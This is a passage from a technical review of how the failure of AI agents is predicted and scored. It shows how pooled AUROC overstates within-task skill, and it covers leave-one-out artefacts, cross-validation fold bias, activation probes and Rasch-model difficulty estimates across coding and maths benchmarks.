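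The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a within-task AUROC of 0.52 would take about 1,000 mixed-outcome tasks of the same kind. In the larger collections, 22% to 28% of tasks have mixed outcomes. At those rates, the model would have to attempt roughly 4,000 tasks several times each.

### Success rates calculated from the attempts being scored

A task's observed success rate, an obvious choice for a difficulty-only predictor, includes the outcome of the attempt it is supposed to predict. This inflates the AUROC substantially when there are few attempts per task. Suppose every task has a true success probability of 0.5, so the tasks don't differ in difficulty. Over many tasks, the observed success rate would still have a pooled AUROC of 0.88 with two attempts per task, 0.77 with four and 0.68 with ten.

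The usual solution is the leave-one-out rate, which scores each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same task. This removes the false skill from the pooled score but creates a problem within tasks. If a task has S successes in k attempts, then

- each success gets (S − 1)/(k − 1), because leaving it out removes a success
- each failure gets S/(k − 1), because leaving it out removes no successes.

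Every failure therefore scores higher than every success at the same task, and the within-task AUROC is 0. At django-10914, for example, each of the nine successes scores 8/9 and the failure scores 1. Over both Django tasks, the leave-one-out rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The difference comes entirely from the 18 same-task pairs, which change from ties to losses.

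With hundreds of tasks, pairs of attempts at the same task hardly affect the pooled score. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* calculated the leave-one-out rate from 255 other attempts at each problem and got a pooled AUROC of 0.981 and a within-task AUROC of 0. The 0 is an artefact of the calculation, and the right within-task reference for a predictor with no information about the run is still 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore use the leave-one-out rate only for pooled scores. For within-task scores, they give every attempt the task's ordinary success rate, so all attempts at a task tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

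They also compared the two rates on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with about four runs per task for each model. Across 18 combinations of model, agent set-up and subject area, the median pooled AUROC was 0.954 for the ordinary rate and 0.855 for the leave-one-out rate. A predictor that knew the true success probabilities should score somewhere between the two, because the ordinary rate includes the outcome being predicted, which raises its score, while the leave-one-out rate is based on only about three other runs, which lowers its score.

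The same artefact affects any predictor that uses the leave-one-out rate as an input. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues combined this rate with features of the current run and could not obtain a meaningful within-task score for the combination. Estimating the rate from some attempts at each task and scoring only the others would avoid this, because every scored attempt at a task would then have the same rate.

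### Scores from different cross-validation folds

Pooling causes a related problem in cross-validation, where researchers divide the data into parts, called folds, and score each fold with a model trained on the others. A pooled AUROC then compares scores from different fitted models.

Suppose there are two folds of ten attempts each, with six successes in the first and four in the second. A predictor with no useful inputs can only learn the success rate of its training data, which is the other fold. It therefore gives 0.4 to every attempt in the first fold and 0.6 to every attempt in the second, so the fold with more successes gets the lower scores.

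| Success in | Failure in | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fold | First fold | 6 × 4 = 24 | 12 |
| First fold | Second fold | 6 × 6 = 36 | 0 |
| Second fold | First fold | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 |
| Second fold | Second fold | 4 × 6 = 24 | 12 |

The pooled AUROC is 40/100 = 0.40, although the predictor has no skill and should score 0.50. With one attempt per fold, the predictor would score 0, for the same reason that the leave-one-out rate does.

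Mozaffari and Nadi note that the bias is usually downward when there is little or no signal, and worst when folds differ in their mix of outcomes. They give each fold a similar mix and compare only attempts from the same fold, so that the same fitted model scores both attempts in every pair. Agent data are prone to this bias because many tasks have only successes or only failures, so a fold made up of whole tasks can easily have an unusual success rate.

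Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues keep all attempts at a task in the same fold. One fitted model then scores all of them, so differences between folds can't affect the within-task AUROC, though they can still lower the pooled one. If a task's attempts were split between folds, a flexible predictor could learn the task's success rate from the training attempts and reproduce the leave-one-out artefact.

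## How well do published predictors do within a single task?

Papers on predicting the failure of AI agents often report pooled AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. In 2026, several researchers rescored predictors of this kind on pairs of attempts by the same model at the same task. In the first few steps of an attempt, most within-task AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.55. They tended to be higher later in the attempt and for weaker models.

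### Coding agents in their first few turns

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on four public collections of repeated agent runs.

| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | three Llama-3 models | 3,591 coding tasks | 80,036 |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 coding tasks | 67,074 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 tasks in ten domains | 6,834 |
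| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 coding tasks | 10,000 |

In more than 99.93% of the success-failure pairs in these collections, the two runs come from different tasks or different models. The researchers' own predictor uses features such as message lengths, error messages, repeated actions and the words in the text, taken only from the first few turns of a run. The next table gives its results on the SWE-agent collection and those of a difficulty-only predictor based on the same model's failure rate at the same task.

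| Information used | Runs scored | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate at the task | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The difficulty-only predictor has by far the highest pooled AUROC, although it uses no information from the run it scores. It does need a record of other attempts at the task. A predictor without such a record, using only the issue text and repository name, had a pooled AUROC of 0.60. Adding the first five turns of the run raised this to 0.69, but much of the improvement could come from information about the task in those turns, since the within-task AUROC was only 0.54.

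On SWE-rebench, the run contained no detectable signal about which attempts at a task would succeed. Between turn 2 and turn 20, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.66 to 0.67. The predictor did better than chance on just under half of the mixed-outcome tasks, as random guessing would.

On LiveClawBench, predictors that used the run had within-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54 and pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75. Each task in the benchmark comes with a domain label and one of three difficulty levels, and a predictor that used only these labels had a pooled AUROC of 0.83. Anyone who chose a monitor by pooled AUROC would therefore have picked one that doesn't use the run.

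### Monitors from other research groups

Poor features might explain these results, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested other groups' monitors. One, Automata, represents a run as a path through a small set of abstract states. Its code was unavailable, so they rebuilt it from the published description. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.565 and a within-task AUROC of 0.507.

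Testing the rebuilt monitor also revealed a flaw in a common way of evaluating early prediction, which is to score a monitor after a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first 25%. Automata was originally scored this way. Nobody watching a live run can tell when it is 25% complete, because that depends on when it will end. Automata's AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 when it was given a similar number of turns and the cut-off didn't depend on the run's final length. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.61, so most of the advantage of the 25% mark probably came from information about how long the run would last.

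EarlyEval is a monitor whose developers had released their code, so it did not need to be rebuilt. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.50. After one step, the within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 across 14 variants of the monitor. At the end of the run, it was still below 0.58, while the pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

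Another released monitor had a pooled AUROC of 0.44 to 0.55 through the first thirty steps of a SWE-rebench run. Later in the run, its pooled AUROC was 0.58 to 0.60 and its within-task AUROC was 0.55 to 0.57. Its pooled AUROC is much lower than EarlyEval's because EarlyEval also estimates how hard the task is, but within tasks the two are about equally good late in a run.

### Probes on activations

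A model's activations might contain signs of failure that its visible behaviour doesn't. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the recorded runs from Latent Programming Horizons through the two models that had produced them. They trained linear probes on the activations at several layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After correction for multiple tests, only one combination of turn and layer was significant, with an AUROC of 0.551 for the Qwen model.

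Adding a feature that encoded the outcome raised the AUROC to 1, so the method could have found a strong signal if there had been one. The activations also predicted the repository almost perfectly and the length of the run with high accuracy. A baseline using three measures of the run's length so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best Laguna-XS.2 probe's at every checkpoint, although the baseline's within-task AUROC was 0.50.

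*It's the Problem, Not the Path* reports the same pattern for mathematical reasoning. Earlier work had found that a probe could predict success from the first four tokens of a solution, with an AUROC of 0.84. The paper tests this result on a public set of 128 MATH benchmark problems, each with 256 solutions by the model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe of nearly the same design had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 (95% interval 0.735 to 0.919) but a within-task AUROC of 0.496.

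The pooled value uses eight solutions to every problem, while the within-task value uses all 256 solutions to the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. Those 22 problems contain 94% of all failures, so the difference in subsets is unlikely to explain the gap.

Four tokens are only a few words and are unlikely to reveal much about the rest of the solution, so the paper repeats the test at nine later points, up to token 512. The within-task AUROC stays between 0.48 and 0.53. The pooled AUROC drops to 0.68 at token 8, 0.59 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onwards. The paper's explanation is that the early activations still carry information about the problem from the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes.

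A predictor can match the pooled AUROC of published probes with very little information about difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* also analyses 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Its predictor is the leave-one-out rate, which is the share of the other solutions to the same problem that are correct. This doesn't use the text of the problem or the solution. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the prediction depended only on whether that one was right. The pooled AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers on probes report. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917.

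### A preregistered test with one attempt per problem

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* also describes a new experiment with 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. Each model made one main attempt at each problem, so the experiment tested whether the first 512 tokens of an attempt improve predictions over a baseline that uses only the question.

The baseline was a logistic regression on the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and the model attempting it. The fuller version added 15 measures from the first 512 tokens, such as how uncertain the model was about each next token and how quickly its activations changed. The features, method and criterion for success were fixed in advance, and the 17 test problems were used only once. The early measures would count as useful if the 95% interval for the improvement in AUROC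 excluded zero.

They didn't meet the criterion. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, an improvement of 0.026 (interval −0.054 to 0.167). On a second outcome, whether the model could usually solve the problem from a fresh start within 4,096 tokens, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78, and the interval for that change also included zero.

This is weak evidence against an early signal. The main comparison had only 33 attempts, and the upper end of its interval would mean an almost perfect AUROC. For Gemma-4, the baseline already ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, so the early measures could not improve on it. For Ministral-3, they raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76 on 17 attempts, far too few to tell whether the gain was real. The repeated solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are much better evidence, because the upper end of their within-task interval is only 0.527.

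### Certainty over a whole answer

Predictors that see a complete attempt have more information. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues studied 660,480 complete answers by five open models to competition mathematics and science questions. One of their measures of certainty, the logit gap, is the difference in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the answer. A large gap means the model strongly favoured some tokens over others.

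The AUROC of the logit gap was 0.583 on pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 on pairs of answers to different questions. The table gives both values for each model, along with the model's accuracy with voting over 256 answers per question.

| Model | Accuracy by majority vote | Same question | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-E4B | 62% | 0.619 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 0.633 | 0.869 |
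| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 0.642 | 0.848 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85% | 0.526 | 0.686 |
| Gemma4-26B | 91% | 0.498 | 0.766 |

They tried four measures of certainty on three benchmarks, and the AUROC was higher for different-question pairs than for same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The choice of measure still matters. Two of the others, the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the probability of the most likely token, had AUROCs of about 0.51 on same-question pairs but 0.70 or more on different-question pairs. A user who tested them only on pooled data could easily think they were suitable for picking the best of several answers to the same question.

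The signal that separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question comes mostly from the end of the answer. The average within-question AUROC, weighting questions equally, was 0.615 for the whole answer, 0.633 for only the tokens that state the final result, and close to 0.5 for the opening tokens. The opening tokens still indicated how hard the question was.

A signal this weak can still help when there are many attempts to compare. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues gave more weight in the vote to answers that had higher certainty over their last 500 tokens. With 256 answers per question, average accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.7%, and four of the five models improved.

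### Later in the run

For agents too, the clearest signals come late. On the SWE-agent collection, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 after 2 turns to 0.653 after 20. Fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the rise could have come from a change in which runs remained. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

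In Latent Programming Horizons, features of the agent's behaviour were near chance in the first ten turns but reached 0.656 on complete runs. On LiveClawBench, predicting from complete runs gave a within-task AUROC of 0.587. Predicting from the model's success rate on its other runs of the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding the complete run raised this to 0.923 but barely changed the Brier score. SWE-rebench is the exception, since its within-task values were flat for the first 20 turns and even EarlyEval was below 0.58 at the end.

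A result near 0.50 after five turns doesn't contradict claims that a monitor can detect failures later in a run. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, for example, raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and also learns from the agent's progress on intermediate tests. But the later a monitor stops a run, the less computation it saves.

### Stronger agents

On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated a within-task AUROC for each of the 17 models. More capable models tended to have lower AUROCs (correlation −0.66, p = 0.004). The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490.

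The values for individual models are imprecise. The collection has about three runs per task for each model and 500 mixed-outcome tasks in total, or about 29 per model. A mixed-outcome task with three runs has only two success-failure pairs. With 29 such tasks, random predictions would give an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The results for the two strongest models are therefore consistent with chance, while the result for the weakest model is more than four standard deviations above chance.

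Other results fit this pattern. In the SWE-agent collection, the within-task AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama-3 model (8 billion parameters) and 0.569 for the largest (405 billion). The SWE-rebench runs, which showed no signal, came from a stronger model than any of the Llamas. Different features don't explain the contrast between the two collections, because using the SWE-rebench features on the SWE-agent runs changed the within-task AUROC by at most 0.035.

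In Zhou, Zhu and colleagues' results, the two most accurate of the five models had the lowest AUROCs on same-question pairs. The other three models don't follow this pattern, and five models are too few to establish one.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call the relationship an association, since the models differ in more than capability. Even so, it is a reason not to rely on a monitor tested only on weak agents. The clearest early signals in these coding data come from Llama-3 models, which are far less capable than current models.

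### Agents trained to state their confidence

If a model's confidence contains little information about its own attempt, training might add some. Besides his work with recorded runs, Hathidara trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on live runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The training rewarded the agent when its stated confidence was close to the eventual outcome. He tried four versions of this reward, plus a control that rewarded the agent only for stating its confidence in the right format.

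The agent then attempted 128 new tasks several times each. The last column of the table counts the versions whose gain over the untrained agent had a 95% interval entirely above zero.

| Comparison | Untrained | Four trained versions | Clear gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 | 4 of 4 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 | 1 of 4 |
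| Within task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 | none |
| Within task and at the same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 | none |

The pooled gain was larger than the control's, which was only 0.019. Pooled AUROC also rose at the first step, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, when the agent has chosen an action but hasn't seen its effect. Within-task AUROC at that step was indistinguishable from 0.5 for every version, so the agent had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it was likely to fail.

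Matching attempts by step is important because the length of a run is informative even within a task. Over all steps, the untrained agent's confidence had a within-task AUROC of 0.651, while a score that fell with each step had 0.750. With steps matched, the agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.633 (interval 0.565 to 0.715). The untrained agent's confidence therefore contained some information about how the attempt was going beyond what the step number gives, and training didn't detectably add to it.

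However, the test could easily have missed an improvement, because only 7 to 13 tasks had mixed outcomes both before and after training. One version of the reward had a within-task AUROC 0.127 higher than the control's in the first three steps (interval 0.062 to 0.189). But this result is based on five tasks, and Hathidara made about a hundred such comparisons, so some would look significant by chance.

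In a second experiment, in the text-adventure environment TextWorld, training did raise within-task AUROC, by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, and both intervals excluded zero. These gains were measured only on tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training. When each version was scored on all of its own mixed-outcome tasks, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.476 before training and 0.506 afterwards, which is no better than chance. The control's AUROC was 0.517.

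The agent also stated its confidence in a readable form more often after training. Hathidara couldn't determine whether the early gain came from this or from better judgement. There was no within-task gain over whole runs.

### Training on attempts at the same task

Most predictors learn from data pooled across tasks, where they can easily predict well by recognising difficult tasks. They might therefore ignore weaker signals about whether a particular attempt will succeed. Training them to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task would fix this.

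Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a model on the SWE-agent collection that learned only from comparisons between runs of the same task. Its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one turn, 0.535 after three and 0.547 after five. Their ordinary predictor scored 0.543 after five turns on a slightly different set of runs, so training only on same-task comparisons made little difference.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* describes a similar attempt, in which a probe was trained on activations after subtracting each problem's average. The subtraction removes most of what identifies the problem and leaves the differences between solutions. The probe was at chance after 4 tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. At token 32, this is a small but real improvement on the original probe, whose within-task interval included 0.5.

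On two of the three problems where separately trained probes did well, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without working through the problem. A monitor that catches this kind of failure could be valuable even if its average AUROC is close to 0.5.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* also trains its monitor on successful and failed attempts at the same task. The monitor reduced token use by 15% to 20% at a false-positive rate of 5%. This reduction can't be converted into a within-task AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the monitor separates successful from failed attempts at the same task.

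### What the tests could have missed

The results near 0.50 don't rule out early signals, and the Laguna-XS.2 runs are compatible with a within-task AUROC of 0.53. The difference between pooled and within-task AUROC is better established. For the probes on those runs, it was 0.107, with a 90% interval from 0.046 to 0.165.

Wrong labels could also hide a signal, because any predictor's AUROC moves towards 0.5 if the tests mark some good fixes as failures. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues corrupted known shares of the labels and measured how far the AUROC fell. They concluded that the labels' actual error rate was too low to hide a within-task AUROC of about 0.60, though it could hide a smaller effect.

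The restriction to mixed-outcome tasks is harder to avoid. On a task the model always fails, a monitor might detect that the agent is repeating itself and correctly predict failure, but the within-task AUROC would exclude that prediction. Someone who already knew the model's record on the task wouldn't need the monitor, but it could be useful on a new task. A low within-task AUROC therefore doesn't mean a monitor's alarms are usually wrong.

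### Scores for each benchmark

Assessors can't distinguish attempts at the same task, and some confidence scores come with one graded answer per question. In both cases, the practical choice is whether to pool questions from different benchmarks.

Ghinassi and colleagues averaged their main results over the four parts of UNO-Bench, with equal weight for each part, instead of pooling them. They wanted to avoid rewarding a confidence score that was only higher on the easier parts. The success rate ranged from about 40% on open-ended questions to over 80% on questions about images. Given the sizes of the parts, about 70% of pairs in a pooled score would span two parts, even if all four were equally difficult.

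Pooling changed which method scored higher. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a measure of how much six sampled answers differ in meaning had the best pooled AUROC, 0.637, while a measure of how closely the model's reasoning matches the audio and images had 0.612. When AUROC was averaged over the four parts, the second measure scored higher, at 0.610 compared with 0.602. The equal weighting of the parts may also have contributed to the reversal.

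Ghinassi and colleagues still use pooled data for some direct comparisons between methods, arguing that differences between parts affect both methods alike and so largely cancel. They cancel only if both methods track the difficulty of the parts equally well, and the reversal suggests they don't.

Separate scores can also reveal failures that an average hides. On audio questions, Gemini's answers were more likely to be wrong when its sampled answers agreed. On the same questions, answers from the model MiniCPM-o 4.5 were more likely to be right when they agreed.

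*PredictaBoard* scores every pairing of a language model and an assessor separately. It trains the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of 11,383 exam questions. It then scores them separately on unused MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of 5,761 reasoning questions they have never seen. Each AUROC therefore covers one model's answers to questions from one benchmark.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also score each model separately, but each AUROC covers questions from all 20 of their benchmarks. The table shows average results for three kinds of assessor, with more weight given to more accurate models.

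| Questions in the test set | Rated demands | Average word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From sets of problems left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

When Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues left whole benchmarks out of training, the assessor based on rated demands dropped to 0.75, from 0.84 on a random selection, and the other two fell much further. Some of the 0.84 could come from recognising which benchmark a question belongs to and how well the model usually does on it. The assessor can't learn those success rates directly for benchmarks left out of training, so the drop is consistent with this explanation, but they mainly attribute it to training data that covered too few combinations of demands.

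Even the 0.75 includes comparisons between questions from different benchmarks, so it isn't equivalent to a *PredictaBoard* score. The simplest baseline predicts the model's average accuracy for every question, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Predicting the model's accuracy on each question's benchmark would be a more demanding baseline, and would show how much an assessor adds beyond knowing which benchmark a question came from.

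## What changes when results from many AI models are pooled?

When a test set contains attempts by several models, a predictor can score well from the model's identity alone. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard, and a strong model succeeds in eight of ten attempts while a weak one succeeds in two of ten. The predictor can then assign a 0.8 probability of success to every attempt by the strong model and 0.2 to every attempt by the weak one.

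| Success by | Failure by | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | Weak model | 8 × 8 = 64 | 64 |
| Either model | The same model | 16 + 16 = 32 | 16 |
| Weak model | Strong model | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.80, but it would be 0.50 for either model alone. The predictor therefore helps someone choose between the two models, but not decide which tasks to give the strong one. With more models, the pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between models. If 17 models make equally many attempts and succeed equally often, 94% of success-failure pairs involve two different models.

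### The Rasch model

To separate the model's contribution from the task's, researchers use the formula σ(θ − β), which combines ability θ and difficulty β. It is called the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. An equivalent form is

log(odds of success) = θ − β

Raising a model's ability by 1 multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7 on every task. The more able of two models therefore has the better chance on every task, and the order of tasks from easiest to hardest is the same for every model. The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − β, so analysts have to choose a zero point for the scale, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

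Ranking AI models by their total number of correct answers comes close to assuming the Rasch model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) starts from the premise that this total contains all the information in the results about a model's ability, regardless of which questions it got right. The paper shows that this premise implies a single dimension of ability and leads to the Rasch model.

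### A predictor that treats every task alike

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, use the Rasch model to show what raises AUROC when a predictor estimates only task difficulty. Each test-taker is an agent, a language model combined with a scaffold, which is the software through which the model acts. The agents' abilities come from their results, and the predictor supplies an estimated difficulty β̂ for each task.

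1. The predicted probability for agent a on task t is σ(θ_a − β̂_t). Since σ is an increasing function, ranking attempts by this probability is the same as ranking them by θ_a − β̂_t.
2. Take a success by agent a on task t and a failure by agent a′ on task t′. The predictor ranks the pair correctly if θ_a − β̂_t > θ_a′ − β̂_t′.
3. Rearranging gives θ_a − θ_a′ > β̂_t − β̂_t′, so AUROC is the probability that the difference in ability exceeds the difference in estimated difficulty.
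4. If every task gets the same β̂, the right-hand side is zero, and AUROC = P(θ_a > θ_a′).

A predictor that can't distinguish between tasks therefore has an AUROC equal to the chance that the successful attempt came from the more capable agent. The formula leaves out ties, which matter with two models (0.64 of the 0.80 comes from correctly ordered pairs and 0.16 from ties) but not with hundreds of agents.

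Krsteski and Meyer checked this on 17 agent benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, web navigation and other work. The main data set has 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. They kept the fitted abilities and changed only the difficulties.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its own fitted value | 0.937 | 1 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0.519 |
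| The same value for every task | 0.715 | undefined |
| Another task's value, at random | 0.610 | −0.011 |

A difficulty predictor with an AUROC of 0.70 on these data would look moderately good, but it would do worse than one that ignored the task. A predictor could reach 0.80 just by knowing which benchmark each task came from.

The 0.937 is somewhat inflated, because the abilities and difficulties were fitted to the same outcomes they were then used to rank. Ge and colleagues show how large this effect can be on GSO, a benchmark where agents make programs run faster. A Rasch model fitted to all the results had an AUROC of 0.92, but one fitted to part of them had an AUROC of 0.81 on the rest. The public GSO results cover 15 agents, so each difficulty estimate depends on very few outcomes.

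### Why shuffled difficulties score below constant ones

Shuffled difficulties give an AUROC about 0.1 lower than constant ones, although neither contains any information about the tasks. The inequality in step 3 explains why. The predictor always ranks the more capable agent's attempt higher when difficulties are constant, but shuffling adds a random number to each comparison, which reverses the ranking if it is large enough.

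In the example with two models, the success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to abilities of about 1.4 and −1.4, a gap of 2.8. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard, but the predictor randomly labels half of them as easy (β̂ = −2) and half as hard (β̂ = 2). The difference between two tasks' labels is then 4 in a quarter of pairs, −4 in another quarter and 0 in the rest.

- When the strong model succeeds and the weak one fails, the predictor now gets only 75% of pairs right. These pairs contribute 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48.
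- When both attempts are by the same model, the labels favour the success as often as the failure, so the contribution is still 0.16.
- When the weak model succeeds and the strong one fails, the labels rescue a quarter of the pairs, which adds 0.01.

AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.65. It stays above 0.5 because the ability gap still determines most comparisons between the models. So a predictor with bad difficulty estimates can score worse than one with no difficulty estimates and still appear better than chance.

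### Ranking tasks within benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer propose scoring the difficulty estimates directly, so that agents' abilities are no longer part of the score. They rescale the fitted difficulties within each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences between benchmarks. They then calculate the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

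Their own predictor combines several kinds of information, including text embeddings and how uncertain five language models are about each successive word of a written analysis of the task. Its rank correlation was 0.399 when other tasks from the same benchmarks were available for training, and 0.225 on benchmarks absent from its training data. The length of the task description alone gave correlations of 0.086 and 0.101 in the same two cases.

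These numbers are on a different scale from AUROC, so 0.399 is not directly comparable with the 0.806 for benchmark averages. A more intuitive measure is the share of task pairs from the same benchmark that a predictor puts in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. In a separate comparison of regression methods, predictors using the same set of features ordered about 68% of pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones. In that comparison, the rank correlation on unseen benchmarks averaged 0.277 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.259 across benchmarks.

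Using rank correlation without rescaling the difficulties would not have solved the problem, since predicting each task's difficulty from its benchmark's average still gives 0.519. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a larger collection of 30 benchmarks. Predicting unscaled difficulty from task descriptions and reference answers gave a rank correlation of 0.508, barely above the 0.465 from benchmark averages. After rescaling, the correlations were 0.298 and −0.081, respectively. The small negative value is expected from cross-validation. Rescaled difficulties average zero within each benchmark, so if a benchmark's training tasks are slightly harder than average, its test tasks must be slightly easier.

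Like AUROC, rank correlation doesn't measure calibration. Someone who wants to keep AUROC can calculate it separately for each agent, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do for each model. The two abilities in step 3 then belong to the same agent, so they cancel.

### The baseline depends on what is new

Another solution is to report a simple baseline's AUROC next to the predictor's. Ge and colleagues do this for three situations, each with a different baseline.

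- For a new task, nobody knows how often agents solve it, but the agents have records on other tasks. The baseline predicts each agent's average success rate.
- For a new agent, the tasks have records. The baseline predicts each task's average success rate among other agents.
- For a new benchmark, none of the tasks has a record. The baseline predicts the language model's success rate on other benchmarks, ignoring the scaffold.

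Besides SWE-bench Verified and GSO, the table includes SWE-bench Pro, which has harder software tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work in a command-line terminal. For new tasks and new benchmarks, the table uses the version of the predictor that combines embeddings with a language model's ratings of each task.

| What is new | Benchmark | Baseline | Predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
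| Task | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.12 |
| Task | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.11 |
| Task | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.07 |
| Task | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.06 |
| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.08 |
| Agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.08 |
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.10 |
| Benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.08 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the predictor has a higher AUROC for new agents (0.930) than for new tasks (0.841), but it improves less on its baseline for new agents. Its AUROC for new agents is 0.43 above 0.5, and the task averages alone account for 0.35 of that. For new tasks, the predictor has a higher AUROC on GSO than on SWE-bench Pro, but it improves more on its baseline on SWE-bench Pro.

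The gains also come from different information. For new tasks, the baseline gives an agent the same score on every task, so the improvement comes from estimating difficulty. For new agents, the baseline already ranks the tasks by average success rate. If every agent has attempted every task, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order, so the predictor can't improve on the baseline for any single agent, and the gain of 0.08 must come from comparisons between agents. Ge and colleagues estimate a new agent's ability by adding the ability of its language model to that of its scaffold, both known from other combinations of model and scaffold. This helps in choosing an agent, but the task averages would work just as well for choosing which tasks to give the new agent.

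### When the model matters less than the task

In LiveClawBench, the collection with 17 models and 134 tasks, knowing which model is running does little to predict success. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report a pooled AUROC of 0.568 for a predictor that uses only the model's identity, 0.826 for one that uses only the task labels, and 0.845 for one that uses both.

In *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026), the tasks differ far more in difficulty than the models do in average score. Of the 17 models, 16 average between 54 and 76 out of 100, and the other averages 31.6. The top model scores 95.6 on easy tasks and 25.9 on hard ones. Across all models, 31% of runs fail at the easiest level and 96% at the hardest.

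The Rasch model reproduces this pattern with just two models and two tasks. In the table, a spread of ±2 means one value is 2 and the other is −2.

| Spread of ability | Spread of difficulty | AUROC, model only | AUROC, task only | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | ±2 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ±1.25 | ±1.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| ±2 | ±0.5 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

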